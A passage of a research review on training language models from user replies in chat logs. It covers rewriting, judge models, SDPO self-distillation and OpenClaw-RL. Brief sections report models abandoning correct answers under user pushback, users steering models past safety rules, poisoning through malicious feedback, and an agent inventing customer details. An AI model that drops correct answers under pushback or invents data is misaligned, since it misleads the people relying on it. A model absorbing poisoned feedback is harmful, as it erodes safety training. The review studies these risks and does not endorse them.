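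The follow-ups helped more on opening requests, where the win rate was 57.0%, against 47.2% for the control. On later messages, the win rate was 49.9%, against 45.9%. Llama may have learned to provide some of what users would otherwise have had to ask for next.

Filtering improved the results much more than the follow-ups did. The researchers used a reward model, Athene-RM-8B, to discard rewrites that scored lower than the original and to remove pairs that seemed to come from poor prompts. The paper reports that training on the guided rewrites improved the WildChat result by 2.5 points and the general benchmarks by 3.3 without this filtering, and by 23.4 and 17.7 points with it. The last two figures don't match the main tables, which imply gains of about 20 and 22, but filtering accounts for most of the gain either way. Reward models normally learn from preference labels, so the method still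 depends on the kind of data that mining is supposed to replace.

The 77.9% on AlpacaEval 2 is the paper's most striking result, but it comes from a method that doesn't need follow-ups. Llama wrote 64 responses to each request, Athene scored them using the user's persona, and training favoured the best response over the worst. Without personas, the same method scored 77.0%. The personas did help Llama suit individual users, raising its win rate on that measure from 52.7% to 61.0%.

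In another experiment, Llama's average accuracy on four tests of mathematical and scientific reasoning rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. The researchers simulated user feedback by taking 10,000 incorrect mathematics solutions in which people had already marked the wrong steps and writing comments such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error." Real users are not always right about which step is wrong. The experiment also didn't test Llama rewriting the solutions without the comments, so the gain can't be credited to the comments alone.

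Ten people also compared the model trained on guided rewrites with the original model, and preferred the trained model in 72.6% of cases. They didn't compare it with the model trained on responses written from scratch, so this result also doesn't show that the follow-ups helped.

### Do judges overlook the benefit?

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) replied to Liu and colleagues in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They argue that feedback does help and that model judges fail to detect the improvement. In their experiments, a model revises the same response twice, once with the user's feedback and once without it. Both revisions start from the same draft, which removes the main flaw in the earlier comparison.

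For their test on real conversations, they extracted complaints from ShareLM and used Gemini 3 Flash to judge whether addressing each one would improve the answer for anyone with the same question. For example, a complaint that a pasta recipe wasn't vegan would fail if the user had never asked for a vegan recipe. Just under half (47.9%) passed. A human annotator checked 165 of these decisions and agreed with 86.1%.

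Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B then revised 1,000 responses. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether each revision resolved the complaint. In a separate test, it chose the better of the two revisions without seeing the complaint.

| Result on real conversations | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint resolved without seeing it | 70% | 26% |
| Complaint resolved after seeing it | 89% | 53% |
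| Judge preferred the revision that used the complaint | 32.5% | 35.0% |
| Same, when only that revision had resolved the complaint | 34.0% | 54.0% |

The last row is the main evidence against the judge. In 215 of Gemini 3 Flash's cases, only the revision that used the complaint resolved it, but the judge chose that revision 34% of the time. A judge that misses most successful corrections will undervalue training data that contains them.

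Don-Yehiya and colleagues suspect that models have trouble recognising a correction they couldn't have made themselves. They tested this by deliberately adding errors to responses. Gemini 3 Flash had to choose between two revisions by Qwen3-8B, only one of which fixed the error. It chose correctly in 87.7% of cases when it could fix the error unaided, and in 72.2% when it needed feedback to do so.

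Wang and colleagues describe a similar difficulty in training, which they call the "signal-or-noise dilemma". When a user's comment is very different from the model's predictions, it may contain information the model lacks or it may be wrong, and the model can't reliably distinguish the two cases. Their system trains the model directly on comments close to its predictions and uses the others to train a separate critic, which suggests changes to a draft.

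### Testing the reply

The increase from 70% to 89% is less impressive than it looks, because one revision was written with access to the comment later used as the scoring criterion. If a model follows a mistaken comment, the judge may still count the comment as resolved. Checking whether comments apply to everyone should remove some mistaken ones, but the score still mainly measures whether a model can follow a comment.

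The scores on real conversations were also unreliable. When people checked whether revisions had resolved the complaint, their agreement with the judge (Cohen's kappa) was only 0.24 on 63 examples, compared with 0.81 on responses with deliberate errors. Many of the 215 cases may therefore not contain exactly one successful correction, and the judge's choice may have been reasonable in some of them.

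The judge's choices support this concern. For Gemini 3 Flash's revisions of real responses, the judge chose the revision that used the complaint in 32.5% of all cases, and in only slightly more (34.0%) of the cases where, according to the scores, only that revision had worked. For responses with deliberate errors, the same restriction raised the figure from 27.2% to 54.6%. Either the judge was much worse at recognising corrections to real responses, or the scores often failed to identify those corrections. The published results aren't enough to tell which.

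The judge also had less information than the user. Given only the opening request about the data file, it cannot detect that the file uses semicolons and could reasonably prefer well-explained code that expects commas. Showing it the complaint would fix this but would again favor the revision written to satisfy that complaint. For code, the obvious solution is to run both versions on the file.

The evidence from errors introduced deliberately is better because the researchers knew what was wrong. Feedback that explained the fix raised the share of corrected responses from 86.3% to 95.6% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 49.2% to 80.8% for Qwen3-8B. (These figures come from the paper's detailed results; its text gives 42.7% and 77.9% for Qwen3-8B.) In a smaller test, telling the models only that something was wrong raised the success rate by 3.4 percentage points for Gemini and 10.3 for Qwen. However,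 all of this feedback was accurate, because the model that introduced each error also wrote the comment about it.

When only one response was corrected, judges chose it in 80.9% of cases for Qwen3-8B and 95.2% in a small test with a third model, GPT-OSS-20B. The 45% failure rate for Gemini 3 Flash's revisions is still a serious problem for anyone using such a judge to measure feedback, but a developer can't assume that every disappointing result comes from a bad judge.

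The reply is also about revision, whereas Liu and colleagues' most damaging results are about training. A model revising a response can use the user's comment, but a trained model has to answer new requests without one, so it must have learned something that applies beyond the original conversation. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their findings to hold for training but didn't test this.

Their explanation could still account for some of the drop on WildBench. They found that revisions with feedback more often changed the substance of a response, while revisions without it more often changed the style. If judges reward polish, a model trained on revisions with feedback might score lower even when its answers are more accurate. To test this, researchers would have to train models on both kinds of revision and score them on tasks where a program can check the result.

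### Feedback that applies only to some users

The 47.9% figure may matter more to developers than the dispute about judges, because it suggests that about half of extracted complaints shouldn't change a model's behaviour for everyone.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, go further by dividing each message into parts. A "Fix" is a requirement that every fully valid answer to the original request must meet, such as a factual correction. A "Spec" is an optional refinement that suits some situations, such as an analogy from cooking. Anything else, including an unrelated request, is "Null" and doesn't count as something to learn.

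The system trains one add-on to the model to satisfy Fixes by default, using Kleine Buening and colleagues' method for learning from replies without classifying them first. A second add-on uses the request and the finished answer to determine whether an optional refinement is needed. In the conversation about the data file, "You lost the column names" would probably be a Fix, but "No, it uses semicolons" would not, because code for a comma-separated file is a valid answer to the opening request as written.

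This should reduce the risk of teaching a model to guess at unstated requirements. But a language model still has to decide what is necessary and what is optional, and it may make the same mistakes here as it does when it judges answers.

### Training with a known outcome

Using tasks with an objective result is one way to avoid the dispute about judges. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, shop in a simulated online store. After each attempt, a simulated user reacted in words, and a second small model read the reaction and decided whether the user was satisfied. Each night, the shopping model trained on the attempts judged satisfactory.

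The store's own program then scored the shopping model on 50 new tasks, from 0 to 100, by how well its purchases matched the requests. The model had no stronger model to imitate, and its score did not depend on a judge's opinion. A model that never trained scored 14 after two weeks, while models trained on attempts the program had marked successful scored about 63.

Training on users' reactions sometimes came close to this and sometimes failed completely. With one version of the reaction reader, two of five shopping models reached 55 and 57, but the other three fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night. In each failed run, the reader had classified one to three polite farewells as approval. In one case, the model had bought nothing, and the user thanked it for trying and left.

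Kongsilp then built a reader that first checked whether the reaction contained a clear verdict. Four of five shopping models scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks. The fifth collapsed after learning from a single polite farewell. Over 60 days, the average fell to about the level of models that judged their own work. The examples remained mostly correct, but there may have been too few to maintain what the models had learned.

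Across 97 two-week runs, those with a higher share of failed attempts in their training data tended to have lower final scores (rank correlation −0.81, where −1 would mean they always did).

In a second set of tests, simulated customers asked for changes to bookings and orders but couldn't see whether the changes had gone through. The reader interpreted their reactions correctly, yet 80% of the attempts it selected were failures that the customer had thanked the model for. Better extraction can't solve this problem, because the customers themselves were mistaken.

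These experiments probably exaggerate how fragile a large chatbot would be. The model learned from very few examples, so one mistake could dominate a night's training. It mostly learned to complete a purchase before running out of steps. Kongsilp also designed the shoppers' reactions.

In the random sample, a response wrongly labelled as praised was usually still a usable example of how a chatbot answers. This may be why Don-Yehiya and colleagues could improve Mistral-7B in 2024 with such unreliable labels. In the simulated store, by contrast, a wrongly accepted attempt taught the model to stop buying.

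## Can a model learn from replies without a feedback classifier?

Most methods so far first decide what a user's message means and then train on that decision. Kleine Buening and colleagues skip the first step. A chatbot can often fix its answer after the user objects, so it can already interpret the reply to some extent. Their method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), trains the model to respond as it would have if it had seen the user's reply in advance.

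### Scoring the same response twice

The model doesn't write a new response. It goes back to the response in the log and calculates the probability of each token twice. The first time, the prompt contains only the conversation up to the request. The second time, it also contains the user's reply, introduced as a future message that should guide the answer. With x, y and o as before, the signal for the i-th token is:

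Aᵢ = log P(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) − log P(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens)

Training makes a token more likely if its signal is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose the code in the running example tells the program to split the file at commas, and the user replies, "No, it uses semicolons". With made-up probabilities, the signals might be:

| Part of the code | Probability without the reply | Probability with the reply | Signal |
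|---|---|---|---|
| The command that reads the file | 0.80 | 0.82 | +0.02 |
| The setting that names a separator | 0.30 | 0.60 | +0.69 |
| The comma | 0.90 | 0.02 | −3.81 |

A "bad" label on the whole response would also penalize the parts that were right. Here, training leaves the reading command almost unchanged, but makes the model more likely to name a separator and much less likely to choose a comma.

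But the model could still learn to avoid commas in general, as it could from a preference pair built from the same exchange. It also won't learn to ask which separator to use, even though asking might be the best response, because the reply in the prompt already specifies the separator.

### Does the signal measure what users want?

Kleine Buening and colleagues connect the signal to a hidden reward, r(x, y, o), which represents how much the user values a response and the conversation that follows. Averaging it over the replies the user might send gives r(x, y), the value of the response. They make two main assumptions:

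- Users tend to send replies with a higher reward, so P(o | x, y) is proportional to P(o | x) × exp(r(x, y, o)).
- The model takes the reply into account as Bayes' rule would, so P(y | x, o) is proportional to P(y | x) × P(o | x, y).

The average signal for a whole response is then:

average of log (P(y | x, o) / P(y | x)) = r(x, y) − log Z(x, y)

Z is a normalising term that makes the probabilities of the possible replies add up to 1. The researchers conclude that, under these assumptions, which they call idealised, SDPO can be interpreted as implicitly maximising the user's reward.

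This conclusion doesn't follow even if the assumptions hold, because Z also depends on the response. If one response's reward is higher than another's by the same amount whatever the user says next, its log Z is also higher by that amount, so the two responses get the same signal.

For example, suppose a model is equally likely to write a good answer or a bad one. Users thank it for 90% of good answers and complain about the other 10%. The percentages are reversed for bad answers. Under the two assumptions, both answers get an average signal of 0.37. A complaint raises the probability of the bad answer, because the bad answer is more likely to have caused it.

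In practice, SDPO prompts the model to use the reply as guidance, so a complaint should make the bad answer less likely. This is sensible, but it doesn't match the second assumption, so the case for the method depends on experiments.

### Curated and random conversations

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, which Shi and colleagues selected from WildChat for signs of feedback. They trained another copy on 14,000 randomly chosen WildChat conversations. The two sets yielded about the same number of triples.

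| Test | Before training | Curated conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| ArenaHard-v2, hard prompts | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| ArenaHard-v2, creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

Curated conversations gave better results than random ones on all five tests. With random conversations, the gain on AlpacaEval was about half as large, and the score on hard prompts, which cover mathematics and coding, fell below its starting value. The paper gives no margins of error for these scores, and some of the differences are small. IFEval has 541 requests, so a gain of 1.1 points amounts to about six requests.

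The best results therefore still depended on a feedback classifier, GPT-4o, which helped select about 3% of WildChat's conversations rather than label responses for training. The random conversations are a better test of learning without a classifier, but the gains from them were too small to be convincing.

Results also varied between models. With the curated data, the smaller Qwen3-4B improved from 37.9 to 46.1 on AlpacaEval, but its score on hard prompts fell from 9.0 to 7.8. Two versions of Olmo3-7B gained 0.9 and 1.4 points on AlpacaEval. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that SDPO works best when the model can reliably interpret the user's reply.

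Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B directly on the logged responses lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9, so imitating those responses doesn't explain SDPO's gains. SDPO also doesn't need a stronger model to write new answers, which removes the main confound in the experiments on rewritten responses.

The experiments lack a control that pairs each response with a reply from a different conversation. The instruction in the second prompt to let a future message guide the answer might change the model's probabilities even when the message is useless. If training with mismatched replies produced similar gains, those gains couldn't come from the users' feedback.

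Another problem is that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 wrote the logged responses, so Qwen and Olmo learned from reactions to text they might never have written. An exact correction would require the probabilities that OpenAI's models gave each token, which the logs don't contain. The researchers use an approximation and accept the resulting bias.

### Why unrelated replies should have little effect

If a reply has nothing to do with the response, it barely changes the probability the model assigns to each token, so the two log-probabilities are almost equal and the signal is close to zero. In one of the researchers' examples, a user asks for an email about a project and then asks, "What is 27*4?" The signals for the email's tokens are all near zero.

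The researchers show this for chosen examples, in a set of 24 that also includes relevant replies, which produced much stronger signals. When a user wanted a more formal email, words such as "Hey" and "Just" got large negative signals. Unrelated replies sometimes produced weakly positive signals, mostly for words the model had been unsure about. That could matter in a large log, where small signals from many neutral messages can add up.

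New requests often build on the previous answer, which makes them harder cases than a sudden arithmetic question. "Thanks, now how do I plot it?" doesn't criticise the code that reads the file, but a model that uses the message as guidance may give a higher probability to a response that includes a plot. Training on that signal could then make the model less likely to stop after loading the file. The examples don't show how often this happens.

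### Bad advice from users

SDPO can also train a model on a mistaken objection. In tests by Lachenmaier and colleagues, some models abandoned correct answers after a scripted user questioned them. If a model gives in like this when the objection is in its prompt, SDPO gives the correct answer a negative signal, and training could make the model less likely to give that answer in the first place.

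Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that the method can't by itself distinguish benign from adversarial feedback. Users might reward evasive or misleading answers, or gradually steer a model toward breaking its safety rules. A model with strong safety training might still refuse after reading such a reply, in which case the probability of its refusal would drop only slightly. The researchers suggest adding principles to the second prompt to guide how the model interprets feedback, but they didn't test this.

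One experiment showed how quickly a simulated user could change Qwen3-4B. The user, simulated by Qwen3-8B, wanted concise, casual summaries suitable for beginners. After 50 interactions, Qwen3-4B's summaries beat those of its untrained version in more than 85% of comparisons, and after 200 interactions they did so in more than 95%. When the user switched to the opposite preferences after 250 interactions, the model adapted to them.

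Qwen3-8B both simulated the user and judged the summaries, using the same preferences for each. The prompt told the simulated user to comment only on those preferences, so the feedback was much clearer than most real replies. The experiment is good evidence that SDPO can follow consistent feedback, but it provides little evidence about whether SDPO can learn from ordinary conversations.

### OpenClaw-RL

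*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar signal but keeps an explicit judgement. The system trains an agent while people use it. After each action, a judge model examines the user's reply or the tool's output and votes +1 for success, −1 for failure or 0 if the result is unclear. The system can also take the majority of several votes.

If the judge finds a useful correction in the reply or output, it also writes a short hint. The system then calculates the probability of each token in the original response with and without the hint. For "No, it uses semicolons", the vote would be −1 and the hint might be to check the file's separator. For "Thanks, now how do I plot it?", the vote would probably be +1, with no hint. Training combines the votes, which are available for most turns, with the more detailed but less frequent hints.

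The judge is a feedback classifier, and its prompt has blunt rules for some difficult cases. It counts a user moving on as a good sign, but an unrelated follow-up as neutral. Under the rule "A change request IS negative feedback", a request for axis labels would count against a plot even if the user thought of them only after seeing it. In the version for personal agents, the prompt includes the response and what followed, but not the original request, so the judge can't check whether the user had already asked for labels.

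Wang and colleagues tested the system on tasks based on school mathematics problems, with three simulated users played by Qwen3-32B. A student wanted answers that didn't look AI-written, a teaching assistant wanted detailed grading, and a teacher wanted friendly comments. The agent, based on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, succeeded when its first response met the user's preference in three sessions in a row. The table shows the average number of sessions this took over five runs. Mem0 and Cognee store information for later use without retraining the model.

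| Method | One model shared by all three users | A separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Votes and hints | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Votes only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Combining votes and hints was clearly better than using either alone. But the combined method was no faster than the memory systems when each user had a separate model. The shared model learned from three users at once, so it probably had more training data by the time it succeeded.

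These preferences were also unusually easy to check. Grading counted as detailed if it had at least 100 tokens, and comments counted as friendly if they contained phrases such as "well done!" These checks don't measure whether the praise was deserved, which a real teacher might care about more.

Learning from hints needed safeguards. The system writes several hints and chooses the one that changes the model's most likely tokens least. In a test with Qwen3-32B as the agent, choosing hints this way took about 12.5 sessions, compared with 16.1 for choosing them randomly and 15.8 for using votes alone. The system also caps how much a hint can affect any one token. In the personal-agent tests, the comma's signal of −3.81 would count as −1. In a separate experiment on mathematics with tools, half of the responses eventually exceeded the length limit without the cap, compared with a fifth with it.

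Other experiments used no simulated users. Adding the judge's votes to a reward for the final result raised the score of tool-calling agents from 0.19 to 0.25 on a set of competition mathematics problems, and the score of agents that operate a graphical interface from 0.31 to 0.33 on tasks from the training set. These results suggest that judging intermediate steps can help, but they don't show that the system interprets people's replies correctly.

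Wang and colleagues warn that malicious feedback could poison a model trained this way, and that a personal model may absorb private information. They recommend stronger filtering of the training data, which would reintroduce more of the classification that direct learning is meant to avoid.

### Later tests and criticisms

Li and colleagues, whose system separates necessary fixes from optional refinements, also tested SDPO on MemoryBench, a benchmark with simulated user feedback. Averaged over five runs, Qwen3-8B's score barely changed, from 49.17 to 49.56, and Ministral3-14B's fell from 49.81 to 48.69. Both models improved on tasks with short inputs and outputs but lost more than four points on tasks with long inputs and outputs.

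The feedback in this test was about each model's own responses, so the mismatch in the WildChat experiments can't explain the poor results. The feedback also wasn't unusually vague, since a language model rated it fully usable in 97.0% of tasks, compared with 50.4% of tasks in a set of real conversations.

Li and colleagues then used the same kind of training on necessary fixes only, and the scores rose to 51.88 and 51.42. Adding a second component for optional refinements raised them to 55.85 and 53.22. These results suggest that sorting the feedback first is worthwhile, although the modified training also kept the model closer to its original behaviour, which may account for some of the gain. SDPO did take less compute to train than the other methods they compared.

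Three papers on agents identify related weaknesses. According to *HINT-SD* (2026), applying SDPO to every step of a long task can apply a correction to actions that were irrelevant or already right. Training only on the steps related to the failure gave an average score of 41.88 on a tool-use test, compared with 31.56 for the best alternative.

A reply can also contain too little information. *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026) describes an agent that invents a customer's details, looks them up, and receives the message "user not found". That message doesn't show that the details were invented, so the method adds a summary of useful information from later in the task. A user reply that says only "That's wrong" has the same problem.

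Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters*, found that adding tool outputs and other results to the second prompt produced only modest gains. When they also trained Qwen3-8B to predict those results, it beat SDPO by 6.4 percentage points on a customer-service test and by 10.71 on AppWorld, a test of completing tasks across apps. In a chat, the equivalent would be predicting the user's next message, but they didn't test that on real conversations.

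### What replaces the label

SDPO removes the explicit label, but the model still has to interpret the reply, and its interpretation determines the training signal. Errors in that interpretation are harder to measure than errors in a label. An auditor can compare a label such as "complaint" with a person's judgement and calculate precision and recall, but has no similar way to decide whether a particular comma should have a signal of −3.8 or −2. OpenClaw-RL is easier to check than SDPO because an auditor can read its votes and hints.

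The model's interpretation of a reply can also change during training, because SDPO uses the current model to score the response both with and without the reply. In a simulated store built by Kongsilp, five shopping models used a different but related method, judging their own attempts after receiving the user's reaction. Their average score rose from 15 to 52 after about six days, fell back to 15 by day 14, and was 5 after a year. A model trained on the true results scored 61 after a year.

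A larger model trained with SDPO might not decline in the same way. The SDPO experiments on real conversations were too short to show whether it would, since they included only two passes through a fixed dataset.

One safeguard is to interpret the replies with a frozen copy of the original model, as Li and colleagues do. A developer could test this copy on replies whose correct interpretation is known, including justified complaints, mistaken objections, complaints about proper refusals and thanks for failed work. If "Shouldn't it be 36?" lowers the probability of a correct answer, the developer would know before training that the model gives too much weight to mistaken objections. SDPO interprets replies with a model that changes during training, so the developer would have to repeat the test throughout.
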